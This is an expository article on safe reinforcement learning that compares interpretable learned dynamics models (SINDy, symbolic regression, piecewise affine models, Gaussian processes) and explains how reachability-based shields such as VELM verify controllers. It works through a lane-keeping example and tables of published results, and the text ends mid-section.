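# Verifying interpretable learned dynamics models in safe reinforcement learning

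## Learned dynamics models and what a safety proof covers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The controller, or policy, is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over an episode. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain states, such as a collision, not occur in the finished system or, in the stricter version, during training either.

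CartPole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push on the cart. In one version, from Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, the safety property requires the pole to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical and the cart within 0.9 units of the centre. The reward in this version is the square of the cart's position, so reward conflicts with safety, and the best controllers run the cart close to the limit.

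Some methods adjust the controller directly from experience, while model-based methods first learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A good model reduces the number of trials needed on the real machine. Engineers can also reason about the model mathematically, which they cannot do with the machine itself.

### The model-based loop

Model-based learning repeatedly collects data, fits a dynamics model and improves the controller. In Wang and Zhu's algorithm, VELM, the current controller acts in the real environment and the program stores every transition as a triple of state, action and next state. It then fits a model to all the triples collected so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves a neural network controller inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. The improved controller returns to the real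 environment and visits states that the old one never reached, and the program uses the new data to correct the model there.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, follow the same cycle with a neural network as the model. They first train it on random actions. In each later round, they gather trajectories with the latest controller, refine the model, and update the controller together with a second network that estimates how far the model's predictions may be off. Training aims for safety over a small number of steps at first, then over more steps in later rounds.

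A single predicted state is of little use for a proof, because no learned model is exact. Wang and Zhu therefore add an error range to their fitted function f. For state s and action a, their model gives the set

F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [−ε, ε]

where ε is a model error bound, large enough to cover every transition in the data. When a new transition falls outside the predicted range, they refit the model. They also redo the safety analysis as the model and controller change, since a proof about the old model says nothing about the new one.

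The loop's first data must come from an unchecked controller. Wang and Zhu place no safety requirement on this controller. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for safety from the first episode. They point out that nobody can certify any controller as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics. They therefore assume a rough prior model with a known limit on its error, and at least one controller that keeps expected harm within bounds under all dynamics that limit allows. A simulator or old recordings might supply the prior model.

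### Limiting violations on average and proving that none can occur

The usual way to write safety into reinforcement learning treats harm as a second kind of reward. Each step carries a cost, for instance 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the designer sets a budget d. The task is then to find the controller with the largest expected reward, subject to

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

where cᵢ is the cost at step i and E is the average over random starting states and disturbances. Vignola and colleagues use this form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts its popularity down to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward, which lets researchers reuse existing theory and algorithms.

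This requirement is weak because it limits only the average violation. With a budget of 0.1, a controller can spend ten steps in an unsafe state in one episode out of every hundred and still meet it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) makes the same objection, that a controller with a low expected violation may still enter unsafe regions.

Verification is a stricter standard than high average reward. It requires a proof that, from every state in a given starting set, the system cannot reach an unsafe state within n steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tried to verify six decision-tree controllers for CartPole, all with near-perfect average reward. The reward in this task fully reflects safety, since the controller earns a point for every step until the first failure. Even so, none of the six passed verification over 200 steps,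 and for one of them the proof stopped after 27.

A failed proof does not by itself show that a controller is dangerous, so König and colleagues searched for real failures and found them in two of the six controllers. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 random episodes would miss the fault more than 99.9 percent of the time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls such a search falsification. It can show that a fault exists, but finding none does not prove that the controller is safe.

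Ma and colleagues use a standard between average safety and absolute proof. They require an entire trajectory to stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − ζ, where ζ is a small tolerance. This limits the share of episodes that contain any violation, however brief. They consider perfect safety impractical to guarantee when the dynamics are unknown. König and colleagues reject probabilistic guarantees as insufficient for deploying reinforcement learning where safety is critical, but they acknowledge that their own proofs need the equations of motion in advance. A model learned from a finite number of measurements has some chance of error, and a guarantee should state how large that chance is.

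### The tools of a proof

The reachable set after i steps, Sᵢ, contains every state the system can be in at that moment. With a controller π and a dynamics function f, it follows from the set before it:

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

If none of the sets up to step n touches the unsafe region, the verified horizon is at least n. One can also calculate backward from the unsafe region to find all the states that might lead into it. Manganaris and colleagues recommend the forward calculation for a known worst-case starting set. The backward calculation gives a running system the set of states from which safety is no longer guaranteed.

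Exact reachable sets soon become too irregular to compute, so verification software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. This over-approximation contains every reachable state, so the system is safe if the box avoids the unsafe region. If the box touches the unsafe region, the system may be unsafe, or the alarm may be false because the overlap lies entirely in the padding, the part of the box outside the reachable set. In König and colleagues' CartPole runs, the median padding per step was at most 0.02 percent of the true width, though it accumulates over many steps. On a second task, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 98.6 percent of the starting regions that the software could not prove safe contained a real failing episode, so few of those alarms were false.

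A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. Wang and Zhu build theirs by approximating the neural controller with a much simpler linear one and computing the linear controller's reachable set in the learned model. The shield allows the neural controller's action if every next state that the model allows lies inside this verified set. Otherwise the linear controller acts as the backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) explains the advantage of shielding: engineers need to verify only the backup, which they can design to be simple. But the shield has to stay in place for as long as the system runs.

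Lyapunov and barrier functions replace the step-by-step calculation with a single function of the state. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system settles at the target. For the rule x' = 0.9x, where x' is the next value of x, the function x² works because it shrinks by a factor of 0.81 at each step. A barrier function is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and it cannot go from negative to positive along any trajectory. Either function gives a proof that holds for all future time, but finding one is hard. Manganaris and colleagues note that a neural network trained to be such a function on sample trajectories may violate the conditions elsewhere, so it must be checked separately.

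### Three claims behind a safety argument

Suppose an engineer has a proof and wants to conclude that the machine is safe. The argument then rests on three claims:

- The safety property says what people mean by "safe".
- The controller satisfies the property in the model, from the stated starting states and over the stated horizon.
- The model is close enough to reality for the result to carry over.

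Verification proves the claim about the controller in the model. The other two claims need a different kind of evidence and are easy to overlook once a proof exists. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) describes a method for verifying controllers against a fixed worst-case model. It lists as a possible harm of the method that a user may believe in a guarantee that does not hold because the environment or the safety property was inadequately described.

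Ma and colleagues' drone experiments show that a verified property can require too little. In simulated drone control, two competing methods achieved long verified horizons, about as long as those of Ma and colleagues' own method, but their drones had learned more or less to stay in place and earned almost no reward. The proofs were correct, but the property only required the drone to avoid unsafe states, which a hovering drone does. A designer who also wants the drone to arrive somewhere has to specify that, for example by requiring it to reach a goal region within n steps from every starting state. König and colleagues verify a property of this type for the car in the valley.

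Wang and Zhu explicitly assume that every real next state falls inside the predicted set F(s, a). Under this assumption, their central lemma guarantees that the shielded controller stays safe in the real environment. They then weaken the assumption. If a real next state falls outside the set with probability below δ at each step, the system is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. If the set misses the real next state once in a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety over 200 steps is about 82 percent. At one miss in ten thousand, it is 98 percent. Long tasks therefore need error bounds that almost never fail, and a small data set is not enough to confirm such a bound.

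### A worked example

Let x be the sideways distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane. Left alone, the vehicle drifts, and any deviation grows by 10 percent per step. The steering applies a correction u = −0.2x. The rule x' = 1.1x + u + e then becomes

x' = 0.9x + e, with e anywhere in [−0.05, 0.05]

Engineers call this the closed loop because it contains both the vehicle and its controller. The term e stands for everything the fitted equation leaves out.

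The initial x lies in [−0.1, 0.1], an interval of width 0.2. Multiplying by 0.9 shrinks the width to 0.18. The error can then move each end outward by 0.05, widening the interval to 0.28. After the next step, the width is 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.352. The width keeps growing, by less each time, and tends to 1.0, where shrinking and error balance (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.0), so x never leaves [−0.5, 0.5]. If the safety property is that x stays within ±0.6, the proof holds for any number of steps.

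Under a stricter property, x within ±0.4, the verified horizon is 13 steps, because the interval crosses the limit at step 14. If a steady crosswind can produce an error of +0.05 at every step, a vehicle that starts at 0.1 will cross the limit, and the alarm at step 14 is true. If the engineer chose 0.05 as a cautious margin and the real errors never exceed 0.025, the alarm is false, because the vehicle stays within ±0.25 forever.

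Without steering, 1.1 replaces 0.9, and the width grows to 0.32, then 0.452, and so on without limit. The table compares four cases, each starting from a width of 0.2.

| Closed loop | Range of e | Width after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | Verified horizon for x within ±0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' = 0.9x + e | ±0.05 | 0.28 | 0.352 | 0.72 | no limit |
| x' = 1.1x + e | ±0.05 | 0.32 | 0.452 | 2.11 | 6 steps |
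| x' = 1.1x + e | ±0.025 | 0.27 | 0.347 | 1.32 | 9 steps |
| x' = 1.1x | none | 0.22 | 0.242 | 0.52 | 18 steps |

Halving the model error lengthens the proof for the drifting vehicle from 6 steps to 9. Even with a perfect model, the proof stops at 18 steps because the starting interval spreads out. Reducing that spread takes a better controller, not more data. For a system that settles, the model error sets the interval's final width. For a closed loop x' = ax + e, with a between 0 and 1 and an error of at most ε, that width is 2ε/(1 − a). With ε = 0.05, the width is 1.0 when a = 0.9 and 10 when a = 0.99, so a system that only just settles needs a far more accurate model for a useful proof.

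Real systems have several state variables, so a matrix replaces the number a. For a linear model to be stable, every eigenvalue of this matrix must be smaller than 1 in absolute value (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*). An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular direction. The paper also describes ways to enforce this condition while fitting a model. Enforcing it makes sense when engineers have physical grounds to believe that the real system is stable. Without such grounds, it makes the model worse, even though it makes the proof easier.

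The calculated widths also depend on whether the software tracks the link between x and u. If it bounds them separately, the first width is 0.36 instead of 0.28, and the later widths grow without limit even though the vehicle settles.

Finally, suppose we have the proof for ±0.6, but the error on the road sometimes reaches 0.08. A vehicle that starts at 0.1 and meets that error at every step passes 0.6 at step 12. The proof's arithmetic is correct, but the bound it assumed on the model error was too small.

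### Four kinds of model

Researchers disagree about which kind of dynamics model to use. Wang and Zhu fit equations that a person can read, using symbolic regression, a search through combinations of mathematical operations. Vignola and colleagues base their theory on Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to every prediction. A third approach reduces a probabilistic model to finitely many states, so that the exhaustive checks computer scientists developed for software apply to it. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, keep the neural network and work on stronger verification, as do Ma and colleagues. The four positions differ on whether a readable model adds anything to certification (the decision by an authority or assessor to accept a system for use), how much a more complex model limits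 what anyone can verify, and whether a proof about the model holds for the real system.

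## The case for learning equations that people can read

Many physical systems follow short equations. A pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and viscous friction is proportional to speed. Wang and Zhu build on this observation. Engineers usually know which mathematical operations are likely to appear in a machine's dynamics, even if they do not know the exact equation. A program can then search for the dynamics model among expressions made from those operations, instead of fitting a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers.

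Supporters of readable equations expect them to extrapolate, meaning that they stay accurate in states the training data did not cover. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar, 2025) compares an accurate neural network to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits and little else. It compares a short equation to Newton's law of gravitation, which explained those orbits and applied far beyond them.

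This benefit depends on finding the right equation, because a short equation with a wrong term can be as unreliable outside the data it was fitted to as any other model. For example, θ and sin θ differ by only 0.7 percent at an angle of 0.2 radians, so it is hard to tell the two apart using data from small swings. At 90 degrees, however, a model that uses θ in place of sin θ overestimates the pull of gravity by 57 percent.

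Wang and Zhu also expect short equations to allow proofs that cover more time steps. A short equation involves few operations, so each step of the reachability calculation adds little padding and the software can track the set to the end of the task. They argue that the padding builds up too fast with a neural network model, citing the report of a 2021 verification competition. Wu and colleagues have since worked on verifying neural network models over longer horizons.

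### Sparse regression over a library of terms

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, in 2016. The engineer first chooses a library of candidate terms. For a mass pushed along a line, the library might contain a constant, the position x, the velocity v, the force p, the product xv and sin x. SINDy assumes that the rate of change of each state variable is a weighted sum of these terms and that most of the weights are zero.

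In matrix form, the program looks for weights Ξ such that

Y ≈ Θ(X) Ξ

Each row of X holds one measured state and action. The matching row of Y holds the rates of change, or the next state if the model works in discrete steps. Θ(X) contains the value of every library term at every measurement. The model is linear in the weights even when the terms are nonlinear, so ordinary least squares finds the weights quickly.

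To set most weights to zero, the program fits all of them, deletes every term whose weight is below a threshold in magnitude, and refits the remaining terms, repeating these steps until there are none left to delete. For the pushed mass, Newton's law gives dv/dt = p/M. If M is 2 kg, a first fit to slightly noisy data might give 0.498p + 0.003 sin x − 0.001xv. The threshold removes the last two terms, and the second fit gives a result very close to 0.5p. Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022) use a similar example in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* and point out that SINDy has in effect measured the mass.

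Arora and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems. For CartPole, one 30-step episode gave a model good enough to train a controller that needed only two more episodes of fine-tuning in the original environment. The model had 164 possible weights, about 70 of them nonzero, while a competing method's neural network model had 613,036 parameters. For a pendulum and for the car in the valley, SINDy recovered the true equations to four decimal places. Arora and colleagues expect the method to work for systems with a fairly simple governing equation, not for arbitrary data sets.

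Their CartPole model approximated sin θ as θ and cos θ as 1, which does little harm because the episode ends once the pole tilts past a small angle. The exact equation for the pole's angular acceleration also divides by an expression containing cos²θ. A weighted sum of library terms cannot produce that quotient unless the engineer has put it in the library.

The number of polynomial terms soon becomes unwieldy as the number of inputs or the allowed degree increases. With n inputs, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 terms of degree two or less, which is 28 terms for 6 inputs and 1,275 for 49. Allowing degree three raises the count for 49 inputs to 22,100.

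### Searching over whole expressions

Symbolic regression learns both the form of an equation and its constants. A common version, genetic programming, starts with a population of random expressions and scores each one on the data. It then alters and recombines the best ones to make the next generation. The score usually rewards accuracy and penalizes length, to keep the final formula short enough to read. Because the search can nest operations and divide one expression by another, it can in principle find the CartPole quotient without being given it.

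Symbolic regression that evolves formulas has to search far more candidates than sparse regression does. Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) chose sparse regression in *SINDy-RL* partly because evaluating many generations of candidate formulas can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

Mower and colleagues compared the two methods on robot arms with seven joints. Their models predict the torque that each joint motor must supply for a given motion. A dynamics model for control usually does the reverse and predicts the motion from the torque, but both predictions rest on the same equations of motion. On a simulated Franka arm, SINDy and symbolic regression both had relative errors between 0.001 and 0.004 on new trajectories, while two neural networks had errors between 0.24 and 1.36.

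The simulated test strongly favoured methods that learn equations. The inputs already included the torques due to inertia, gravity and the interaction of moving joints, all calculated from the true model of the arm. The correct answer was therefore the sum of three inputs plus a friction term proportional to the joint's speed. Both equation-learning methods can express that sum exactly, while a neural network has to approximate it.

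The results were different on a real arm, the WAM. Mower and colleagues trained the models on three recordings and tested them on a fourth, each about a minute long. SINDy fitted the training data best, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18, but its errors on the fourth recording were between 4 and 60. The neural networks' errors on that recording were between 0.47 and 1.28. Symbolic regression did best on it, with errors between 0.18 and 0.58, about the same as on its training data.

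SINDy's library for this arm contained all 1,275 terms of degree two or less in 49 inputs, many of which were velocities and accelerations estimated from noisy position readings. With one fixed threshold, SINDy kept too many terms, and the equations were too long to print in the paper. Sparse regression therefore does not guarantee that an equation will be short or reliable.

The symbolic equations were short but left out a good deal. For the fifth joint, the entire formula is torque = 0.146 × joint velocity, with a relative error of 0.48 on the fourth recording. Mower and colleagues used a basic search restricted to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a better-tuned search might improve on this. For now, a safety proof based on such a model would need a wide error range. Mower and colleagues also criticize an earlier symbolic friction model for a robot arm because nothing ensured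 sensible predictions at speeds outside its training range. The same criticism applies to any learned formula that engineers use outside the range of its training data.

### Simple rules for separate regions

Some systems change their behaviour abruptly. While a ball is in the air, gravity takes about 0.49 metres per second off its upward velocity every twentieth of a second. When the ball hits the floor, its velocity reverses. A single smooth formula fits this motion poorly, but two simple rules fit it well. A piecewise affine model divides the states into regions and gives each region its own rule of the form

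x' = Ax + Bu + c

where x is the state, u the action, A and B are matrices, and c is a constant vector.

Abdulsamad and Peters (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Hybrid Models*, learned both the rules and the regions from data. The program alternates between estimating which rule produced each data point and refitting every rule to the points assigned to it. It also learns how likely the system is to switch from one rule to another, given the current state and action.

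With two rules, the piecewise model predicted the bouncing ball better than neural networks did over horizons of up to 80 steps, or four seconds. The experiments also included a pendulum and a cart with a pole, for which the model used between three and nine rules. Neural networks and Gaussian processes predicted these systems well when the data recorded the angle as its sine and cosine, but less well when the data recorded the angle itself, which jumps from π to −π as the pole passes the bottom. The piecewise model worked with both kinds of data.

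Abdulsamad and Peters also used local rules to imitate neural network controllers. The simplified controllers needed 100 parameters instead of 4,545 for the pendulum, and 280 instead of 17,537 for the cart and pole. They still swung up and balanced both systems more than 95 percent of the time.

These models are only partly readable. In the prediction experiments, a small neural network decides when to switch rules, so an engineer can read each rule but not the boundary where it starts to apply. Regions with flat sides would be easier to inspect, but Abdulsamad and Peters warn that using them often leads to an explosion in the number of regions. They also list poor scalability as a drawback of their own method.

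Piecewise models also have a practical problem inside a learning loop. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* verified controllers with a hand-built piecewise linear model. Wang and Zhu reject this for their own method because their dynamics model changes each round, and an engineer would have to rebuild the approximation every time.

### SINDy-RL: large savings in data, and models that diverge

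SINDy-RL, developed by Zolman and colleagues, uses sparse regression to learn the dynamics model in model-based reinforcement learning, starting from data collected with random or preset actions. If the reward depends on something the sensors do not measure, SINDy-RL also learns a formula for the reward. After training, it can fit a polynomial to the neural network controller so that the final controller is also readable.

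SINDy-RL fits a group of models to random resamples of the data and takes the median of each weight. The spread of the weights indicates how uncertain a prediction is. For a single predicted quantity at state x, the variance is

Var(x) = Θ(x) C Θ(x)ᵀ

where Θ(x) is the row of library terms evaluated at x and C is the covariance matrix of the weights. The variance is low where the program has collected data and high elsewhere. It is not a model error bound, because all the models draw on the same library. If the library lacks a term that the system needs, they can agree closely on a wrong prediction.

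The first of the three simulated environments in the experiments was a harder CartPole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller has to swing it up. SINDy-RL solved it with about 100 times fewer interactions than PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a model. Its library contained terms up to the second degree and could not represent the exact equations, but the approximation was good enough for the task. A version with only linear terms failed, and two methods with neural network models also failed, although Zolman and colleagues suspect that the neural network methods would have succeeded with much more data.

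In the second environment, a swimmer with three segments had to travel as far as possible. The best of 20 SINDy-RL controllers did nearly 30 percent better than the best of 20 PPO controllers, with one-fiftieth of the samples.

In the third, the controller rotated a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce its drag. A full simulation of the flow has thousands of variables, but the learned model tracked only the lift on the cylinder and the rate at which the lift changed. After 4,600 interactions, one SINDy-RL controller had cut drag by 8.7 percent. The best PPO controller needed 100,000 interactions to cut it by 8.9 percent. Collecting the experience for a single controller update took more than four hours in the full simulation and 12 seconds in the learned model.

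The results on the cylinder varied widely between runs. After 13,000 interactions, the better half of the 20 SINDy-RL controllers had overtaken the best PPO controller, but the bottom quarter performed poorly. Zolman and colleagues attribute the poor runs to models that diverged early in training and gave misleading rewards, combined with unlucky starting weights in the controller.

Learned polynomial models are generally prone to diverge. Squared terms grow quickly once the state is large, so a small error can send the predicted state towards infinity. SINDy-RL handles this by restarting the simulation whenever the state leaves a fixed box. This is enough for training but would not help a proof, because the reachable set of a diverging model also grows without limit. Zolman and colleagues suggest building known physics, such as conservation laws or resting points, into the fit.

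The polynomial controllers also had mixed success. For the swing-up task, a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients matched a network with 4,674 parameters. For the cylinder, the polynomial cut drag by only 3.7 percent, because the network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in opposite directions, which a low-degree polynomial cannot reproduce. These experiments measured reward and data use and included no safety property to verify, so they support the claim that short equations reduce data use but do not test the claim about proofs.

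### VELM: from a learned equation to a verified shield

Wang and Zhu's VELM (2024) addresses the claim about proofs. It learns an equation, verifies a simple controller against it, and uses the result to supervise a neural network controller.

Candidate equations are built from a small grammar of variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and cosine. A genetic programming tool called Operon searches these expressions for the ones that best predict the recorded next states. For CartPole, it returned one equation per state variable. The simplest, x' = x + 0.02v, gives the new position as the old position plus the velocity times the length of a time step.

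VELM adds an error interval [−ε, ε] to these equations. While the neural controller trains in the learned model, VELM draws a random error from the interval at each step. During verification, it considers every error in the interval at once.

**Distilling the controller.** Verifying the neural controller directly would be difficult even with a simple dynamics model. The linear controller that stands in for it has separate coefficients for each time step:

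π(s, t) = K(t) s + b(t)

For CartPole, which has four state variables and one action, a linear rule takes five numbers per step, or 1,000 for a 200-step task. The rule cannot match a neural network everywhere, but it can come close near the states that the system visits at a given step.

The linear controller must imitate the network and also pass verification. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how to improve a failing controller, so VELM measures how far the reachable set extends into the unsafe region. The penalty is the largest violation by any state in the set at any step, so it is zero only if the entire reachable set is safe.

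In the worked example of the lane-keeping vehicle, the rule is x' = 0.9x + e, with errors of up to 0.05, and the reachable set grows to ±0.451 over 20 steps. If the safety property requires x to stay within ±0.4, the penalty is 0.051. Strengthening the steering from u = −0.2x to u = −0.3x changes the rule to x' = 0.8x + e. The vehicle then stays within ±0.25, and the penalty falls to zero.

VELM adjusts the coefficients to reduce a weighted sum of the imitation error and the penalty, and it increases the penalty's weight while any violation remains. The verifier does not supply derivatives, so VELM estimates a direction of improvement by making a small random change to the coefficients and the opposite change, verifying both resulting controllers, and comparing their penalties. Each adjustment therefore takes many runs of the verifier.

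The verifier is Flow*, a program for reachability analysis of nonlinear systems. It encloses the reachable states in Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within one ten-millionth.

The polynomial in a Taylor model preserves the link between the state x and the action u. In the lane-keeping example, it keeps u as −0.2x and combines 1.1x − 0.2x into 0.9x, which avoids the extra width that comes from bounding x and u separately. VELM's simple forms help here because both the dynamics model and the linear controller become polynomials with small remainders.

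The analysis produces verified sets S₀, S₁, and so on up to the last step, H. At time t, the shield allows the neural controller's action a in state s if the predicted set F(s, a) lies entirely inside one of the sets S₀ to Sₜ₊₁. Otherwise the linear controller acts, using its coefficients for a step whose verified set contains s.

The limit of t + 1 ensures that the backup controller does not run out of verified steps. From a state in Sᵢ, the linear controller is provably safe for another H − i steps. After the next action, H − t − 1 steps of the task remain, which is no more than H − i as long as i is at most t + 1.

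The safety theorem then follows by induction. The system starts in S₀. If the shield allows the neural action, it has already checked that the next state lies in a verified set. If the linear controller acts from a state in Sᵢ, the next state lies in Sᵢ₊₁, because the verifier included every state the controller could reach. So the system never leaves the verified sets. Each step assumes that the real next state falls inside F(s, a), and the weaker bound (1 − δ)ᵗ covers the case where it occasionally does not.

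In an adaptive cruise control task, where a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it, the shield sometimes intervenes well before a collision is near, because braking may come too late once the gap is small. Without the interventions, the neural controller in Wang and Zhu's example brakes too slowly and crashes.

### VELM's results on ten simulated tasks

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, with five random seeds for each. They mainly compared it with SPICE, a method that approximates a learned neural network model with a linear one and checks actions a few steps ahead. Overall, VELM had 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also had fewer than MBPPO-Lagrangian, a model-based method that only limits the average number of violations. In most tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as SAC, an algorithm that ignores safety.

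The table lists how often each shield overrode the neural controller. The last column is the share of VELM's running time spent constructing the shield, calculated from the times Wang and Zhu report.

| Task | VELM interventions | SPICE interventions | VELM time spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 8% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 23% | 78% | 5% |
| Obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% | 5% |
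| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% | 38% |
| Road with a speed limit | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Loop around an obstacle | 17% | 44% | 23% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% | 23% |
| CartPole, reward for moving the cart | 16% | 55% | 55% |
| CartPole, reward for swinging the pole | 1% | 78% | 3% |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% | 70% |

On CartPole, SPICE overrode the controller in 81 percent of steps and VELM in 12 percent, yet SPICE had far more violations. Wang and Zhu attribute this to the linear approximation, which leads SPICE to block safe actions and miss dangerous ones. Frequent interventions also slow learning, because the neural controller can rarely learn from the results of its own actions. A bound on lost reward that Wang and Zhu take from earlier work contains a term proportional to the intervention rate.

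LALO20 shows this drawback in VELM itself. The task models a network of molecules with seven state variables, and the system starts close to the unsafe region. VELM intervened in 49 percent of steps, and this was the only one of the ten tasks where it earned clearly less reward than SAC. VELM and SPICE both had almost no violations, so VELM's advantage over SPICE in this task is its higher reward.

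On average, VELM spent about 9 percent of its time learning the dynamics model and 28 percent on the shield. Searching for equations was therefore practical on problems of this size, despite the general warning that symbolic regression takes a lot of computation. The shield's share varied much more, from 3 percent to 70 percent. The number of state variables does not fully explain the variation, since two of the CartPole tasks have the same four variables, but the shield took 3 percent of the time on one and 55 percent on the other.

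The comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to the readable equations, because VELM differs from SPICE in more than its use of equations instead of a neural network. VELM has a linear backup controller, while SPICE corrects each action separately. VELM also analyzes the whole task rather than looking five steps ahead, and it encloses the reachable states with Taylor models rather than working from a linear approximation. The longer horizon or more precise verifier might account for much of the 99.7 percent improvement. Giving VELM's shield a neural network model, or giving SPICE a symbolic one, would isolate the effect of the equations.

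The tasks also suit the method, because all ten are simulations whose dynamics someone wrote as equations. CartPole's equations use only operations from VELM's grammar. The results show that VELM works when a short equation exists, but they provide little evidence about machines like the WAM arm, where the best short equations still had large errors.

Almost all of VELM's unsafe steps came from its first controller, an unprotected neural network with random weights, and on a physical machine those steps would be accidents. Every later controller had close to zero violations.

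Equation learning may offer a way around this because it needs little data. Arora and colleagues collected their 30 CartPole steps by alternately pushing the cart left and right, with an occasional random push, so that the pole would not fall immediately. An engineer could often design a gentle first controller of this kind. But while 30 steps may be enough to find an equation, they are too few to establish a trustworthy error range. Wang and Zhu suggest combining VELM with existing recordings, which could supply a first model before the machine moves.

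### Work since 2024

In Dixit's *Learning from Less* (2025), SINDy models built from 75 interactions with the car in the valley and 1,000 with a simulated lunar lander reproduced each state variable with a correlation above 0.997. They reduced total training steps by a modest 35 and 20 percent, respectively, with comparable final performance. In *Interpretable and efficient data-driven discovery and control of distributed systems* (2025), Wolf, Botteghi and Manzoni apply interpretable model learning to two fluid-flow problems and report better sample efficiency and stability than a method without a model.

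Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues provide theory for the SINDy approach in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*. They assume the true dynamics are a sparse combination of terms from a large library, plus noise. Their algorithm maintains a set of models consistent with the data so far and plans optimistically within it. They prove what they describe as the first regret bounds for this setting. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best controller, so these bounds limit the reward lost during learning but do not by themselves prevent unsafe states. The WAM results cast doubt on the sparsity assumption for real machines.

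In verification research, König and colleagues prefer readable expressions for the controller and take the equations of motion as given. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a way to build a shield from equations without computing reachable sets. A person writes a symbolic controller that allows several actions in each state, then proves it safe with an interactive theorem prover, software that checks each step of a human-guided proof. The shield permits the actions that the proven controller allows.

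This approach addresses two limits of VELM. Reachability-based shields guarantee safety only for a bounded number of steps, which is enough for a fixed-length episode but not for a machine that runs all day. They also usually represent uncertainty as a bounded error added at each step, as VELM does with ε, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* includes examples of uncertainty that this form cannot express. The drawback is that a theorem prover depends on a person to find the proof, whereas VELM builds a shield for each new model automatically.

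## The case for Gaussian process models

VELM's error range, ±ε, is the same in every state, so it is too wide where the equation is nearly exact and may be too narrow in states the system has never visited. A Gaussian process gives each prediction its own error range, narrow near past measurements and wide far from them. Supporters of these models use the range to decide where a learner may go. The learner starts in a small region where engineers already trust a simple controller. It takes measurements there, which narrows the error ranges, and then extends the region to other states it can now prove safe.

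### How a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In a dynamics model, the input z combines a state and an action, and the output is one component of the next state, so a system with four state variables usually gets four Gaussian processes. The kernel k(z, z') is the assumed covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

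k(z, z') = exp(−|z − z'|² / 2ℓ²)

Inputs much closer together than the length scale ℓ have nearly equal outputs, and inputs several length scales apart are almost unrelated.

Let y be a list of N measurements with noise variance s². Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process*, give the standard formulas for the prediction at a new input z:

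μ(z) = κ(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ κ(z)

Here κ(z) is the vector of covariances between z and the measured inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean μ(z) is the prediction, and the posterior variance σ²(z) measures its uncertainty.

With a single exact measurement y₁ at z₁, the formulas reduce to μ = k(z₁, z) y₁ and σ² = 1 − k(z₁, z)². At a distance of 0.1ℓ from the measurement, the standard deviation σ is 0.10. At ℓ it is 0.80, and at 3ℓ it is almost 1, its value before any data. The prediction μ is also close to zero at 3ℓ. Engineers with a rough physical model can use the Gaussian process to learn only that model's errors. Far from the data, the predictions then return to those of the physical model.

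For a fixed kernel, the variance formula uses only the locations of the measurements, not the measured values y. σ therefore stays small near the data even if the measurements contradict the kernel's assumptions.

### What a person can and cannot read

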